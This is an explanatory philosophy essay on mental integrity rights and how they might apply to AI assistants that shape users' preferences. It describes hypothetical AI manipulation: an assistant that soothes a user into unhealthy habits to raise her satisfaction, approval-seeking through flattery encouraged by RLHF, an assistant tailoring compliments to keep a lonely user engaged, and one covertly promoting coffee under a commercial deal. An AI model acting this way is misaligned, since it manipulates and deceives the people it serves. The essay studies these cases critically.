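# Mental Integrity Rights and AI Systems That Can Change the Preferences They Serve

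## What is mental integrity, and how could an AI assistant affect it?

Mental integrity is the condition of a mind free from significant interference without consent. The idea follows the older one of bodily integrity. Over the past decade or so, a number of lawyers and philosophers have argued that the law should protect it as a right, mostly with brain implants, scanners and stimulators in mind. AI assistants, programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language, can change what people believe and want by talking with them, without acting directly on the brain. This is awkward because an assistant's job is to serve those same wants.

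*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with an example. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. Should the assistant follow her earlier instruction or her later one?

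In a second version, the developers have trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. In training, soothing her worries about her health left her more satisfied than continually encouraging her to eat well, so the assistant soothes her. With its support, she settles into a routine of unhealthy eating. She is content and sincerely approves of how things turned out. The Alice who first asked for help would have been horrified and called the assistant's conduct manipulative.

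Her contentment is poor evidence that the assistant treated her well, because the assistant produced it by changing her. Plenty of good influence works the same way. If a teacher gets a bored pupil to love chemistry, the pupil will approve of the change, and few people would hold that against the teacher. A person's later satisfaction therefore can't establish whether an influence was good or bad.

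Records of real use are consistent with this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations between people and language models that had a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user by distorting their picture of reality, value judgments or actions. Users rated these conversations favourably, as measured by the share of ratings that were thumbs up. Where the transcript indicated that someone had actually adopted a false belief because of the assistant, the share was still above the average for all conversations. It was well below average where the assistant had actually distorted a person's value judgments or actions. These low ratings offer limited reassurance, because the signs used to identify those cases often included regret, and people who regret a conversation mark it down. A contented Alice would show no such sign and might not be counted at all.

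Alice's story raises two separate questions. The first is which kinds of influence an assistant may have on the people it serves. The second is which of a person's preferences, among those she has had, has now or could have, should determine what the assistant does (the authoritative preference). When Alice orders fast food in the first version, nobody has influenced her improperly, as far as we know from the story. She changed her mind, or got hungry, and the assistant still has to choose which of her preferences to follow. Even if everyone agrees that the soothing assistant wronged Alice, that doesn't settle what it should do tomorrow, when a contented Alice asks for a burger.

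### Preferences, and what lies behind them

A preference is a ranking or evaluation of options that guides choice. Alice, for example, prefers soup to a burger. A belief is about how things are, such as her belief that burgers are bad for her heart. A desire is a pull towards something, and a person can feel one without acting on it or approving of it, as Alice may when she smells chips. Her values are the standards by which she judges her desires and would defend her choices, and they presumably include health. Carroll and colleagues observe that the exact distinctions between these concepts are hotly debated.

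The distinctions matter because preferences often depend on beliefs. If Alice orders the soup only because she thinks it is low in salt, she may change her order when she learns that it isn't. Her preference for the soup was derived from that belief, but her more fundamental preference for looking after her heart stays the same.

An assistant can learn a preference, inform it or change it. It learns one when it works out from Alice's past orders that she likes soup. It informs one when it tells her truthfully how much salt the soup contains and leaves the ranking to her. It changes one when it leads her to rank the options differently by some means other than improving her grasp of the facts, such as flattering her or praising burgers every evening for a month. The soothing assistant clearly did more than inform, but it is hard to say what it changed. It may have given Alice false beliefs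 about her arteries, only calmed her, or made her care less about a long life. Carroll and colleagues do not say which, and Alice would have a different complaint in each case.

Even learning people's preferences can cause problems, because the standard techniques infer them from what people choose or approve of, and people's choices also reflect their cravings, moods and mistakes. In one example from Carroll and colleagues, such a technique could infer from a weak chess player's moves that the player intends to lose. In another, a person eats a doughnut after saying that they wouldn't want to. The data show that the person ate the doughnut, but not whether they preferred it or gave in to temptation.

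### How human approval trains an assistant

An assistant may talk Alice out of her own plan without anyone having intended it to. Developers commonly train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A language model writes two or more answers to the same request, and human raters pick the one they like best. The developers use many such choices to build a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. The more one answer outscores another, the more likely a rater is to prefer it. Under the most widely used formula, a rater has a 73% chance of choosing an answer that scores one point higher than the alternative, and an 88% chance if it scores two points higher. The developers then adjust the assistant over many rounds so that its answers score higher. They can also use ratings from ordinary users, such as a thumbs up, in this process.

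The score stands in for what people want, but it measures what they approve of after reading the answer, which may already have influenced them. Carroll and colleagues argue that this kind of training can therefore reward a model for winning the rater's approval by any available means, including flattery, an authoritative tone and hiding information. Approval won by flattery counts the same as approval for a helpful answer. This is a reason to expect trouble, but it doesn't prove that a given assistant has gone wrong. Whether the pressure extends beyond single answers to a person's lasting preferences depends partly on how far ahead the training optimizes, which Carroll and colleagues model formally.

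### Mental integrity and its neighbours

The right to bodily integrity protects people against significant interference with their bodies without consent. Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, understand the right to mental integrity as its counterpart for the mind. In an example they take from the legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel, someone spikes drinks in a restaurant with a substance that increases appetite. The diners may come to no harm and may enjoy their dinner more, but somebody has altered what they want without their knowledge. Alice's case is similar in that she also ends up eating more and liking it, but the assistant used words rather than a chemical. Douglas and Forsberg doubt that a persuasive argument would infringe the right, even one that changed a mind a good deal.

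Cognitive liberty is the freedom to decide for oneself about one's own mind, including whether to use means of altering it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neuroethics* describes students who take methylphenidate, a drug for attention disorders, to help them study. A student can appeal to cognitive liberty to justify taking the drug, or to justify refusing it when everyone else in the class takes it. *On Neurorights* (Ienca, 2021) reports that most definitions cover only changes made by neurotechnology, meaning devices that record or influence brain activity. A broader definition also covers social media and online manipulation.

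*The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues from cognitive liberty that when a person reasons with the help of an AI system, systematically disrupting that system interferes with how the person thinks and needs a proportionate justification. On this view, Alice could presumably object to a company abruptly altering an assistant she had come to think with, as well as to an assistant altering her.

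Mental privacy is protection against others reading or inferring one's mental states. *AI as IA* (2025), a discussion of using AI to augment human intellect, asks whether an employer or school would infringe mental privacy by making people use a device that monitors their attention. In Ienca's account, the right also covers what others infer from indirect data about a person's thoughts and feelings, so the information need not come from the brain. A chat log in which Alice worries about her cholesterol would seem to qualify.

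Freedom of thought is an existing human right, recognized in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. It is absolute, and the United Nations Human Rights Committee has stated that it permits no limitations. A government that indoctrinates its citizens is the standard example of a violation. Mental privacy, by contrast, would probably allow exceptions, as ordinary privacy does when the police obtain a warrant.

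"Neurorights" is the umbrella term for proposed or enacted rights that protect the brain and mind, and authors usually frame them around neurotechnology. A typical example is mental privacy for data from a brain-reading headset. A few go beyond protection. The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and his co-authors, for example, include fair access to technologies that improve mental capacity.

### Interference or harm

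Authors use "mental integrity" in two senses, and the difference decides whether Alice has a case at all. For Ienca and Andorno (2017), in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, mental integrity is protection from mental harm. An action threatens it only if the action directly accesses and manipulates neural signals, lacks the person's informed consent, and results in physical or psychological harm. Douglas and Forsberg require no harm, and they leave open which means of influence count. (There are wider definitions too. Ienca cites one by the philosopher Andrea Lavazza under which nobody may read, spread or alter a person's mental states or brain data without consent in order to condition that person, which folds mental privacy into mental integrity.)

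Under Ienca and Andorno's definition, the soothing assistant doesn't violate Alice's mental integrity, because conversation doesn't directly manipulate neural signals. The questions of whether she consented and whether a bad diet and a good mood add up to harm never arise. Under the interference definition, these questions remain open. From here on, therefore, "mental integrity" means freedom from significant interference without consent, whether or not the interference does harm.

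People constantly change one another's minds without asking permission, so a right against interference has to specify which changes count. Otherwise, it would forbid a large part of ordinary life. The harm definition has much less of this problem, which is a point in its favour.

### Where the idea of neurorights came from

Ienca traces the debate to two writers on cognitive liberty, Boire in 2001 and Sententia in 2004, who were responding to arguments over brain imaging and cognitive enhancement. Bublitz and Merkel's "Crimes Against Minds" (2014) proposed a legal right to mental self-determination. Douglas and Forsberg describe this right as including both freedom from mental manipulation and a positive freedom to determine the contents of one's own mind. The article's examples include the spiked drinks, subliminal images in an online shop, and an electrode that covertly modulates someone's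 brain activity, so it was concerned with more than brain devices.

In 2017, Ienca and Andorno proposed four new human rights: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. The last protects a person's identity, and the continuity of their mental life, from alteration by others without consent. Ienca and Andorno took genetics as their precedent. Genetic testing had already led to international declarations of rights that nobody had needed before, such as the right not to know one's own genetic information, and they expected neuroscience to make new rights necessary too. About half a year later, a team of 25 researchers coordinated by Yuste and Sara Goering published an article in *Nature* on both neurotechnology and AI, calling for international treaties to include clauses protecting neurorights.

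Lawmakers took up the idea quickly. *Neurorights vs. neuroprediction and lie detection* records that Chile's Congress approved a constitutional reform endorsing rights to physical and mental integrity in April 2021, and that the United Nations Human Rights Council has since adopted a resolution on neurotechnology and human rights. *Neurorights*, a comparison of legal reforms in the global south, describes the fourfold division of 2017 as the most influential framework today, but warns against treating it as closed or mandatory.

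The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some critics of the movement fear a special law for the mind and brain would draw attention away from more common and more insidious intrusions, such as the mass collection of behavioral data. They fear it might even weaken the protections against those intrusions. An assistant that learns about Alice from her messages is much closer to this kind of data collection than to a brain electrode.

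Ienca and Andorno concentrated on devices because they judged older techniques, such as psychoactive drugs and hypnosis, to be limited in efficacy, unreliable and poorly targeted, and so less of a challenge to existing law. They granted that these techniques had posed threats to mental integrity long before devices did, and they thought their analysis applied to them too. Their judgment about the older techniques was empirical, and they made it before anyone had an assistant like Alice's.

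## Why would people have a right against interference with their minds?

The usual argument starts with rights over the body. Douglas and Forsberg imagine an intruder who creeps into your bedroom while you sleep and injects you with a tiny amount of sterile saline. You feel nothing, then or later. He has still wronged you, and more seriously than if he had only stood in the room. The right to bodily integrity explains the difference, because someone can violate it without harming you. Could someone wrong you in a comparable way by interfering with your mind?

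Douglas and Forsberg develop three reasons for the law to recognize a right against interference with the mind. Such a right would fit people's intuitions about particular cases, it would follow from the reasons people already give for bodily integrity, and new technology has weakened the old objections to it. These are moral reasons, of the kind a legislator would weigh if free to decide either way. Douglas and Forsberg don't claim that the reasons succeed. They say they are "not at all convinced", and they allow that there may be a decisive case against the right.

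### Two cups of coffee

A barista thinks one of her regular customers looks a little down, so she slips a mild, short-acting antidepressant into his coffee. His mood lifts for a few hours. In a second case, the customer looks wheezy, the drug is for asthma, and he breathes more easily for a few hours. Neither man consented, both feel better, and the two drugs intrude on the body to about the same degree. Douglas and Forsberg still find the antidepressant case more seriously wrong, or wrong in a different way. They explain the difference by saying that giving the antidepressant breaches two duties, one not to interfere with the customer's body and another not to interfere with his mind.

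Deception alone doesn't seem to explain why the antidepressant is worse, because both drugs can mislead the customer. He may credit his job or marriage for the antidepressant's effect on his mood, or leave his inhaler at home after drinking the asthma drug. Someone who sees no difference between the two coffees is harder to answer, but brainwashing offers a separate example. Hypnotizing people against their will or changing their desires with subliminal images seems wrong, and bodily interference can't be the reason, since these practices do almost nothing to the victim's body.

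To get from a moral duty to a legal right, the argument also requires that enforcing the duty through a right would be desirable, or at least permissible. Douglas and Forsberg take this for granted.

Bublitz and Merkel start from the law's uneven treatment of body and mind. They find it strange that cutting someone's hair or causing a few seconds of minor pain can be a crime, while deliberately causing mental suffering often isn't. The contrast is real but not total. English criminal law treats some psychological injury as bodily harm, though the Crown Prosecution Service advises that the injury must amount to a recognizable psychiatric illness, so fear, distress and panic are not enough. However, this argument is about suffering. A legislature could correct the unevenness by punishing serious mental harm more readily, and that would not strengthen the case of the customer whose mood was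 lifted.

Bublitz and Merkel's argument about governments bears more directly on interference. Suppose a state could change its citizens' desires and beliefs painlessly, without harming their bodies or spending years on indoctrination. Bublitz and Merkel find it evident that the state must not do so, and they infer that there must be a right that forbids it. Douglas and Forsberg reply that this is too quick, since perhaps states should keep out of people's minds simply because they would typically do more harm than good. That is a good reply for governments, but it works less well for the barista, who did her customer some good. One can still say that secretly medicating customers would end badly as a general practice, but this seems to apply to both coffees, so it doesn't explain why one is worse.

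### From the body to the mind

The usual reasons for accepting a right to bodily integrity extend fairly easily to the mind. One is self-ownership, the idea that people own themselves in roughly the way they own their property. Another is personal sovereignty, the idea that people have authority over themselves like a state's authority over its territory. Both apply primarily to the self, and they cover the body because it is the self, part of it, or closely connected to it. The case for covering the mind is at least as strong. Some philosophers hold that the self is the mind and that the body is its container, and on their view self-ownership would protect the mind better than the body.

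Others defend bodily integrity as a safeguard for autonomy, meaning a person's control over her own life and her freedom from domination by others. Their defense requires only that unwanted touching tend to reduce autonomy, even if some cases, like the saline injection, hardly do. Interference with the mind can threaten autonomy just as much. A person loses control of her life, on any leading account of autonomy, when someone hypnotizes her against her will.

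One could reject this argument by giving up the right to bodily integrity, but few people would want to. A stronger objection is that ordinary conversation changes people's minds all the time but hardly affects their bodies. The same reasons may therefore apply to both and yet support a much narrower right for the mind, because a broad right against mental interference would restrict everyone else far more than a broad right against bodily interference does.

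### What new technology adds

Defenders of a right against mental interference often cite brain stimulation and similar technology. Douglas and Forsberg interpret these appeals as responses to people who think the right is unnecessary or unworkable.

One such objection is that nobody can interfere with a mind from outside, so it needs no protection. Bublitz and Merkel think this view may have been reasonable in the 1940s but that technology has since refuted it. Crutchfield, in *Mental Privacy, Cognitive Liberty, and Hog-tying*, replies that minds have always been open to outside influence and that people didn't know how open. If so, new devices didn't create the need for a right. But this hardly helps opponents of the right, because it means the objection was always wrong.

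Another objection is that existing law already protects the mind, because drugs and implants enter the body and so fall under bodily integrity. Douglas and Forsberg answer with the example of a housemate who notices that your leg is sore. One night she sneaks into your room and holds magnets just above your scalp, which alters activity in the parts of your brain responsible for pain (an existing technique called transcranial magnetic stimulation). The pain eases over the next few days. She never touched you and did you no harm. Douglas and Forsberg think that she acted wrongly and doubt that a right to bodily integrity could cover what she did. Sneaking into your bedroom is a wrong in itself, which complicates the example a little, but she would seem no more entitled to use the magnets while you dozed on a shared sofa.

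Finally, some worry that courts can't police mental changes because they can't see them. Brain imaging might supply the evidence, but this is mostly a hope. It is hard to imagine a scan that would show Alice caring less about her health because of what an assistant told her, and her chat log would probably be better evidence.

### Lucien's dreams

Douglas has since defended a moral right, which people would have whatever the law said, in *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference* (2024) and, with Forsberg and Julian Savulescu, in *An Intuitive Argument for a Moral Right Against Mental Interference* (2026). In the 2024 article, a right means only that others owe the person a duty, which weightier reasons can override. Douglas describes a wrong, rules out rival explanations for it one by one, and considers what is left.

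Your housemate Lucien has been gloomy and won't see a counsellor. While he sleeps, you put electrodes on his head and run a small current through the mood centres of his brain. He feels much better for a week. Douglas thinks you have wronged Lucien, but how?

You seem to wrong Lucien if you interfere with his gloomy mood without giving him a chance to refuse, but the lack of that chance doesn't seem to explain why. You can compliment a stranger's outfit without giving him a chance to refuse, and you don't wrong him. Refusal seems to matter only where some other right is at stake. Reducing Lucien's control over his moods doesn't seem to explain the wrong either, because you still seem to wrong him if a brain tumour caused his gloom and he had no control over it anyway. The wrong also doesn't seem to lie in making his mood the product of someone else's interference, because you still seem to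 wrong him if a barista had already been causing the gloom by spiking his coffee with a drug.

You might have disturbed Lucien's reasoning or his pursuit of his aims. To rule this out, Douglas supposes that the barista's drug affects only Lucien's dreams, in which he lies on his back, watches clouds and feels somewhat gloomy. He never remembers them. Your current makes the dreams a little less gloomy and doesn't change his waking life. Douglas thinks that you still wrong him, "at least mildly". Part of the wrong is to his body, but the wrong would seem smaller, or at least different, if the current had changed his brain to the same extent without affecting his mind. Douglas concludes that the rest of the wrong is against Lucien's mind.

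The argument answers the suggestion that bad effects alone explain the intuition, since Lucien is never worse off. But each step also removes some of what made the original case disturbing. When only the mood of a forgotten dream is at stake, the intuition is faint, and a right that rests on it may be weak too. Crutchfield reports no intuition that people have such a right and calls that part of the dispute a draw.

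### The liberty of everyone else

Crutchfield's main objection comes from an old problem for libertarians. When your neighbour cooks with the windows open, particles of food drift into your house and up your nose. If your property rights forbid every intrusion, your neighbour can't cook. Philosophers call this problem hog-tying, where everyone's liberty is protected so strictly that nobody can use it. Crutchfield argues that strong protection of the mind has the same result, because people constantly intrude on one another's minds. For example, the wording of a question changes people's moral judgments, a player who stops cooperating in a game gets others to stop, and a billboard puts thoughts into passing drivers' heads.

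Defenders of the right therefore have to separate these everyday influences from the ones they fear, and Crutchfield finds a problem with each available test. If influences are objectionable when they bypass reason, then the effects of wording are objectionable too. A test based on trickery would not rule out a state openly forcing prisoners to undergo treatment to reform their thinking, and one based on pressure would not rule out secretly drugging people. Intention doesn't work either, because a picture framer chooses a frame in order to change how people see the painting. Nor does the size of the effect, since wording alone can turn someone against a public health measure and a brain intervention may do very little.

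A trickery test and a pressure test each miss a case that the other covers, though. A test that counted either trickery or pressure would cover both the secret drug and the forced treatment, without covering the picture framer. Crutchfield considers the two only separately. The combined test would still miss Lucien's case, because nobody tricked or pressured him while he slept. It also makes the right look much like the familiar rules against deception and coercion.

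Crutchfield asks for a boundary that sorts every case correctly, but even bodily integrity doesn't have one. Douglas and Forsberg point out that you don't infringe someone's bodily integrity by waving a hand near their arm and making the hairs quiver, or by telling a story so disgusting that they retch. You would infringe it by spiking their drink to make them retch. People manage with a rough threshold and a sense of which means are unacceptable. But the whole purpose of much of what people say to each other is to influence, so a vague boundary does more harm for the mind than for the body. Crutchfield is right that defenders who call for further research or public debate about the boundary have put off the main task.

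Crutchfield agrees that a government must not drug the water supply to make its citizens obedient, but thinks that bodily integrity or a right against harm can explain why, without a right against mental interference. Those rights offer less protection against the housemate with the magnets, who neither touches nor harms anyone. Crutchfield also leaves room for a right against surveillance of the mind, because other people's surveillance, unlike their influence, is not a normal part of thinking. On this view, Alice's rights over her mind would give her a stronger complaint against a company that read her fears than against one that changed them.

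### Doubts about the concept

In October 2024, the *Journal of Medical Ethics* published a symposium on the right. Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel (2024) made the most sceptical contribution, *Neurorights in question*. They argue that some experts define the right so broadly that violations appear everywhere, which trivializes the serious ones. They think that talk of rights leads people to trust consent too much, and that the concept often conflates putting something into a brain with reading something out of it. They also consider the concept superfluous, because autonomy, manipulation, privacy, bodily rights, harm and the exploitation of vulnerabilities already explain what is wrong in most cases. They conclude that policymakers should either use those concepts or define the right much more narrowly.

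Existing definitions give them some support. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* collects several based on control. Lavazza writes of a person's "mastery" of mental states, and Hildt of control over brain states. Brain states and mental states are different, as Lucien's case showed. Nobody has mastery of their mental states in any strict sense, either. People have thoughts they didn't choose, and someone enjoying a film can't just decide to find it dull.

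Some philosophers would reserve the term for interventions that bypass people's reasoning and leave them feeling alienated from their own minds. This definition is more precise, but it excludes the contented Alice, who feels entirely herself. Others would ground the right in distinctive features of having a mind, such as a first-person point of view and the ability to work out one's own moral principles. This helps explain why minds deserve protection, but not which influences violate them, since a good argument can also change a person's moral principles.

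Two other papers in the symposium try to find a role for mental integrity that autonomy can't fill. Zuk (2024), in *Mental integrity, autonomy, and fundamental interests*, thinks that an account based on autonomy could be revised so that it isn't too broad, but that it can't account for people who lack autonomy. A newborn baby, for instance, has no autonomy, but others could still interfere with its mind. Zuk therefore grounds mental integrity in the simpler capacities to feel, think and will, and in the interests that come with them. This shows that autonomy alone doesn't cover every case, but it only partly answers Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel, whose list also includes harm and bodily rights, which do apply to babies.

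*A healthcare approach to mental integrity* (Wajnerman-Paz, Aboitiz and colleagues, 2024) starts from mental health, understood as more than the absence of illness. It argues that people have a right to interventions that restore and sustain mental and neural function, and a right against interventions that threaten it. This separates mental integrity from control over one's own mind, and hence from autonomy. But the right then seems not to cover harmless interference, because the mind of the man with the antidepressant in his coffee works well, and so, as far as anyone can tell, does Alice's.

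Aas later replied directly to Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel in *In defence of mental integrity*. Aas compares mental integrity with the integrity of a territory or a body of data, which stays integrated only if its boundary holds. On this view, the mind's boundary differs from those that define people's rights over their bodies, selves or lives, so a right to mental integrity wouldn't be redundant. Crossing that boundary without consent need not always be a trespass, so the right wouldn't forbid ordinary conversation. This is the right kind of answer, but it still needs to specify where the boundary lies, and Aas concludes only that we may well need such a right.

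*Neurorights as Hohfeldian Privileges* takes the more deflationary view that mental integrity and cognitive liberty are best understood as privileges, in the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's sense. A claim puts other people under a duty, whereas a privilege only means that its holder has no duty to act otherwise. If these rights are only privileges, people do no wrong by thinking as they like, but others don't necessarily have a duty to leave their thinking alone.

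### Means, effects or neither

If people had a right against certain effects on their minds, such as any large change in what they want, a persuasive argument that caused such a change would violate it just as a drug would. Crutchfield's objection would then be very hard to answer. Wajnerman-Paz and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only threats to mental function as violations, but the right they propose would do little for people whom others change without damaging their mental function.

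A right against certain means fits the cases better, because it can treat an argument and an electrode differently even when both lead to the same belief. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* takes this approach and analyses the right as a right to form attitudes in light of reasons. Douglas also takes this approach in *Protecting Minds* (2026), arguing from self-ownership as well as from intuition. Douglas's version of the right covers some actions that change a person's mental states through processes insensitive to the reasons for or against the change. Brain stimulation without consent is the clearest example, but Douglas also includes some psychological methods, such as subliminal images and loot boxes, which are randomized prizes in computer games.

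The arguments moderately support such a right, provided that it excludes trivial influences and can be outweighed. Someone who doesn't share the intuitions about coffee and dreams can reasonably do without it. They would lose less than its defenders suggest, since the rules against harm, deception and bodily interference already cover most of the worst cases, but they would struggle to explain what the housemate with the magnets did wrong.

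Even a right against certain means has to take some account of effects, if only to decide which influences are trivial. In *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"* (2026), a short piece about the book, Douglas suggests that an interference may be worse the more important the mental state it alters. A state can be important because much else in the mind depends on it, as with a scientist's trust in the scientific method, or because the person identifies with it, as with an attachment to a friend who died long ago. Douglas is unsure whether knock-on effects also make an interference worse. Suppose someone slips a drug into your coffee to cheer you up, and you develop a passion for model trains, partly because you are less gloomy. If that new passion doesn't count, then soothing Alice may have been a fairly small interference, if it was one at all, because it relieved some worry. If it does count,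 so does her lost interest in eating well.

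## Does a right to mental integrity cover influence through conversation?

Most of the examples used to support the proposed right involve a drug, a magnet or an electrode, but an AI assistant can influence people only through words. Rival proposals draw the right's boundary in different places, which determines whether it covers what an assistant does. Three invented cases make these proposals easier to compare.

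Ben, a teacher, wants to open a restaurant and asks his AI assistant to help with the business plan. It correctly shows him that his figures don't add up and that he would probably lose his savings. He gives up the plan and is miserable for a month.

Ruth lives alone and talks to her AI assistant most evenings. It has adapted its compliments to whatever keeps her talking, and she now prefers its company to her sister's.

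Tom used to drink tea. The company behind his assistant has a deal with a coffee chain, and for eight months the assistant worked favorable mentions of coffee into recipes, jokes and holiday tips. Tom now prefers coffee, enjoys it and does not know why he switched.

Most people would presumably say that Ben has no complaint and that Tom has one, if only a small one. Ruth's case is harder.

### Control, harm and significance

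In *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology*, the legal scholar Sjors Ligthart compares three ways of defining the right. Under the one Ligthart calls the Mental Control View, the right protects people's control over their own mental states. People have little of this control, though Dore-Horgan and Douglas argue in *Thinking What We Want* that people have a right to seek more. Ligthart grants that an interest in control may explain why people should have the right to mental integrity, but thinks a judge can't use that interest to determine which influences infringe the right. Tom didn't choose to like coffee, and Ben didn't choose to find the figures convincing either.

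The Direct Harmful Interference View is Ienca and Andorno's definition. It excludes all three cases, as it excluded Alice's, because words don't act directly on the brain. The usual defence of requiring directness is that people can question what they hear or read before it shapes what they want, but can't question an electric current. Ligthart accepts this for the sake of argument but rejects the requirement because it would take away protection that people already have. Under European human rights law, spoken threats of violence and defamatory articles can infringe a person's mental integrity. Indoctrination, the standard example of a violation of freedom of thought, doesn't require a device either.

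Requiring harm works no better. *The Mystery of Mental Integrity* (Zohny et al., 2023) asks the reader to imagine a loved one sincerely saying that you are a disappointment. The words might devastate you, but it doesn't follow that you have a right to be protected from them. A right against harm also might not cover the secret current that cheered Lucien up. In the three cases, a harm condition gives the wrong result, because Ben suffered for a month while Tom is enjoying his coffee.

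Ligthart therefore favours the Significant Mental Interference View, on which the right covers any interference without consent that passes some threshold of seriousness, whatever the means. The threshold is vague, but human rights law often uses vague thresholds, which courts apply case by case. For the body, the threshold is low enough that taking a swab from inside someone's cheek without valid consent passes it. If the threshold for the mind were equally low, the right would seem to cover the news, advertising and family quarrels.

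Ligthart doesn't think this is a serious problem. Human rights mainly bind states, so one citizen who upsets another doesn't usually infringe them. People also consent, at least implicitly, to much of what influences them, for example by choosing to read the news or continuing to listen to someone's argument. And an infringement isn't always a violation, because most of these rights are qualified, meaning the state may limit them for a good enough reason. In Germany, for example, the constitutional right to develop one's personality freely includes feeding pigeons in the park, but a town may still forbid it. The more directly an influence works, leaving people less control, and the more it harms them, the stronger the justification has to be.

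This handles Ben's case well. He asked for help and kept reading, and there were strong reasons to tell him the truth. Ruth's consent is more doubtful, because Ligthart's idea of implied consent requires people to be generally aware of what is influencing them. She notices the compliments, but not that they have adapted to keep her talking. Tom notices nothing, so he can't have consented, but his new taste may be too trivial to count. Cassinadri (2025), in *The Right to Mental Integrity*, lists Douglas's proposed criteria for significance: how many mental states an interference affects, how central they are, and how large and lasting the change is. Tom's switch to coffee may last, but it is a small change to a few peripheral mental states, whereas a change of religion would clearly count.

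The point about states is much less helpful here, because a right that binds only states would not cover the companies that make the assistants, and those companies are who Ruth and Tom would complain about.

### A right to respond to reasons

Suppose someone stands on a soapbox in a busy street and shouts a compelling argument. Passers-by can't help hearing it, and some change their minds about an important question. In *The Right to Mental Autonomy* (*Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, 2024), Ratoff points out that this is a significant interference to which nobody agreed, yet the speaker has done nothing wrong. A right against significant interference without consent therefore seems to forbid too much. Ratoff instead analyses the right, under the name "mental autonomy", as a right to form attitudes in light of reasons.

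A reason is a consideration that counts for or against an attitude or an action. People form an attitude in light of a reason when their awareness of it causes the attitude in the normal way and their response reflects how strong the reason actually is. Ratoff uses "reason" broadly, so the smell of fresh bread is a reason to feel hungry, and sad music is a reason for certain feelings.

Ratoff adds the condition that the reasons must be overt, so that they don't affect people by bypassing their awareness. This condition responds to cases of subliminal advertising, such as an online shop that shows customers a brand too briefly for them to notice, so that they come to prefer it because it feels familiar. The shop seems to wrong its customers even though familiarity can be a decent reason to choose a shampoo, since familiar brands tend to be widely used and widely used brands tend to be satisfactory.

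On this account, Ben has no complaint, and he wouldn't have one even if he had never asked for advice. This explains the case better than implied consent does. Some philosophers are more wary of honest arguments. In *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025) agree with the philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi that interfering in someone else's "transformative choice" (roughly, one that changes the person who makes it), even by rational persuasion, is much less likely to be justified than people think. Opening a restaurant might be such a choice. But Ben asked for help with his plan, and it would be odd to help him while hiding the sums.

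Tom has a complaint, because the cheerful mentions of coffee gave him no overt reason to prefer it. Ruth's case is less clear. If sad music can be a reason to feel sad, a compliment can presumably be a reason to feel pleased. But preferring the assistant to her sister is a much larger response, and the compliments give her little reason for it.

Lies are a bigger problem for the account. In one of Ratoff's examples, somebody tells you over the phone that they have dyed their hair black, and you believe them. Ratoff holds that this doesn't violate your right, whether or not the claim is true. By the same reasoning, an assistant could tell Ruth that it had looked forward to their chat all day without violating her right. A separate rule against deception would fix this, but much of Ruth's protection would then come from that rule rather than from the right to mental integrity.

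### Too strict, and not strict enough

A 1978 television advertisement for Tab, a diet cola, shows beautiful people drinking it while a song calls it a drink for beautiful people. The song also mentions that Tab has only one calorie, but that is the only reason the advertisement gives to buy it, so on Ratoff's account the use of beautiful people makes the advertisement at least somewhat wrong. The same seems to be true of many nudges, which change how people encounter their options without removing any of them. For example, an employer can raise pension contributions by changing the default on the form. Yet most people don't regard such advertisements as wrong, and many approve of nudges like this one.

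Ratoff has several replies. People do tend to call such advertisements manipulative when asked. Readers who buy a fashion magazine know what kind of advertisements it contains, so they may have waived their right. A nudge may be wrong in one respect and still permissible overall because it does enough good. Or the influence may be rational after all. The philosopher Neil Levy argues that a default works as a recommendation, and that a recommendation from a reliable source is a reason to follow it.

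The reply that good effects can outweigh the wrong largely works, since it isn't absurd to say that the cola advertisement wrongs its viewers very slightly. The reply that the influence is rational is riskier for Ratoff. If a beautiful face is a reason to trust what someone says about a cola, a warm manner may be a reason to think an assistant is a good friend, and Ruth then has a much weaker complaint.

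The account can also be too lenient. Suppose everything Tom's assistant tells him about coffee is true and relevant. It mentions that the café near his office is excellent and that coffee would cost him less than his favourite tea, but never mentions anything in favour of tea. Tom is aware of each reason and gives it its proper weight, so every remark passes Ratoff's test. But the selection misleads him, because he assumes he is hearing a fair sample of the reasons.

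Perhaps the selection itself bypasses Tom's awareness, though Ratoff leaves a similar question about nudges open. *Neurorights as Hohfeldian Privileges* argues that a duty to correct other people's misapprehensions would be too onerous, and nobody can mention everything. But a duty not to pass off advocacy as advice is much narrower. A barrister wouldn't breach it, because everyone knows that barristers argue for one side, but Tom thought he was getting holiday tips. A flood of selected true reasons passes Ratoff's test as it stands, but it shouldn't when the speaker hides the purpose behind the selection.

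### Equal treatment for equal effects

Some philosophers doubt that it matters whether an influence acts on the brain directly or through the senses. Ligthart reports Levy's argument that influences through the senses often bypass people's reasoning too, and that they cause far more injustice and harm than brain interventions do. Some brain interventions may also leave reasoning intact. Cassinadri describes an example from Zohny and colleagues in which a device records information from one brain and delivers it to another, and the recipient can consider it as if they had heard or read it. Directness would then be only a rough guide to how much control a person has. According to the parity argument, brain interventions and other influences with equal effects deserve equal treatment.

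If so, the coffee campaign was about as bad for Tom's mind as an electrode that gave him the same preference would have been. The electrode would still be worse overall because it would also interfere with his body. Ratoff uses this difference to explain why brain interventions seem worse than subliminal messages.

Treating conversation and brain intervention alike could mean being stricter about conversation or more permissive about brain intervention. Douglas's *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too* examines two defences of nudging, one by Levy and one by Andreas Schmidt. As the title indicates, Douglas thinks that anyone who accepts that nudges treat people as rational agents should accept that some nonconsensual brain interventions can too. A reader could take this as a defence of those interventions or as a reason to be more suspicious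 of nudges.

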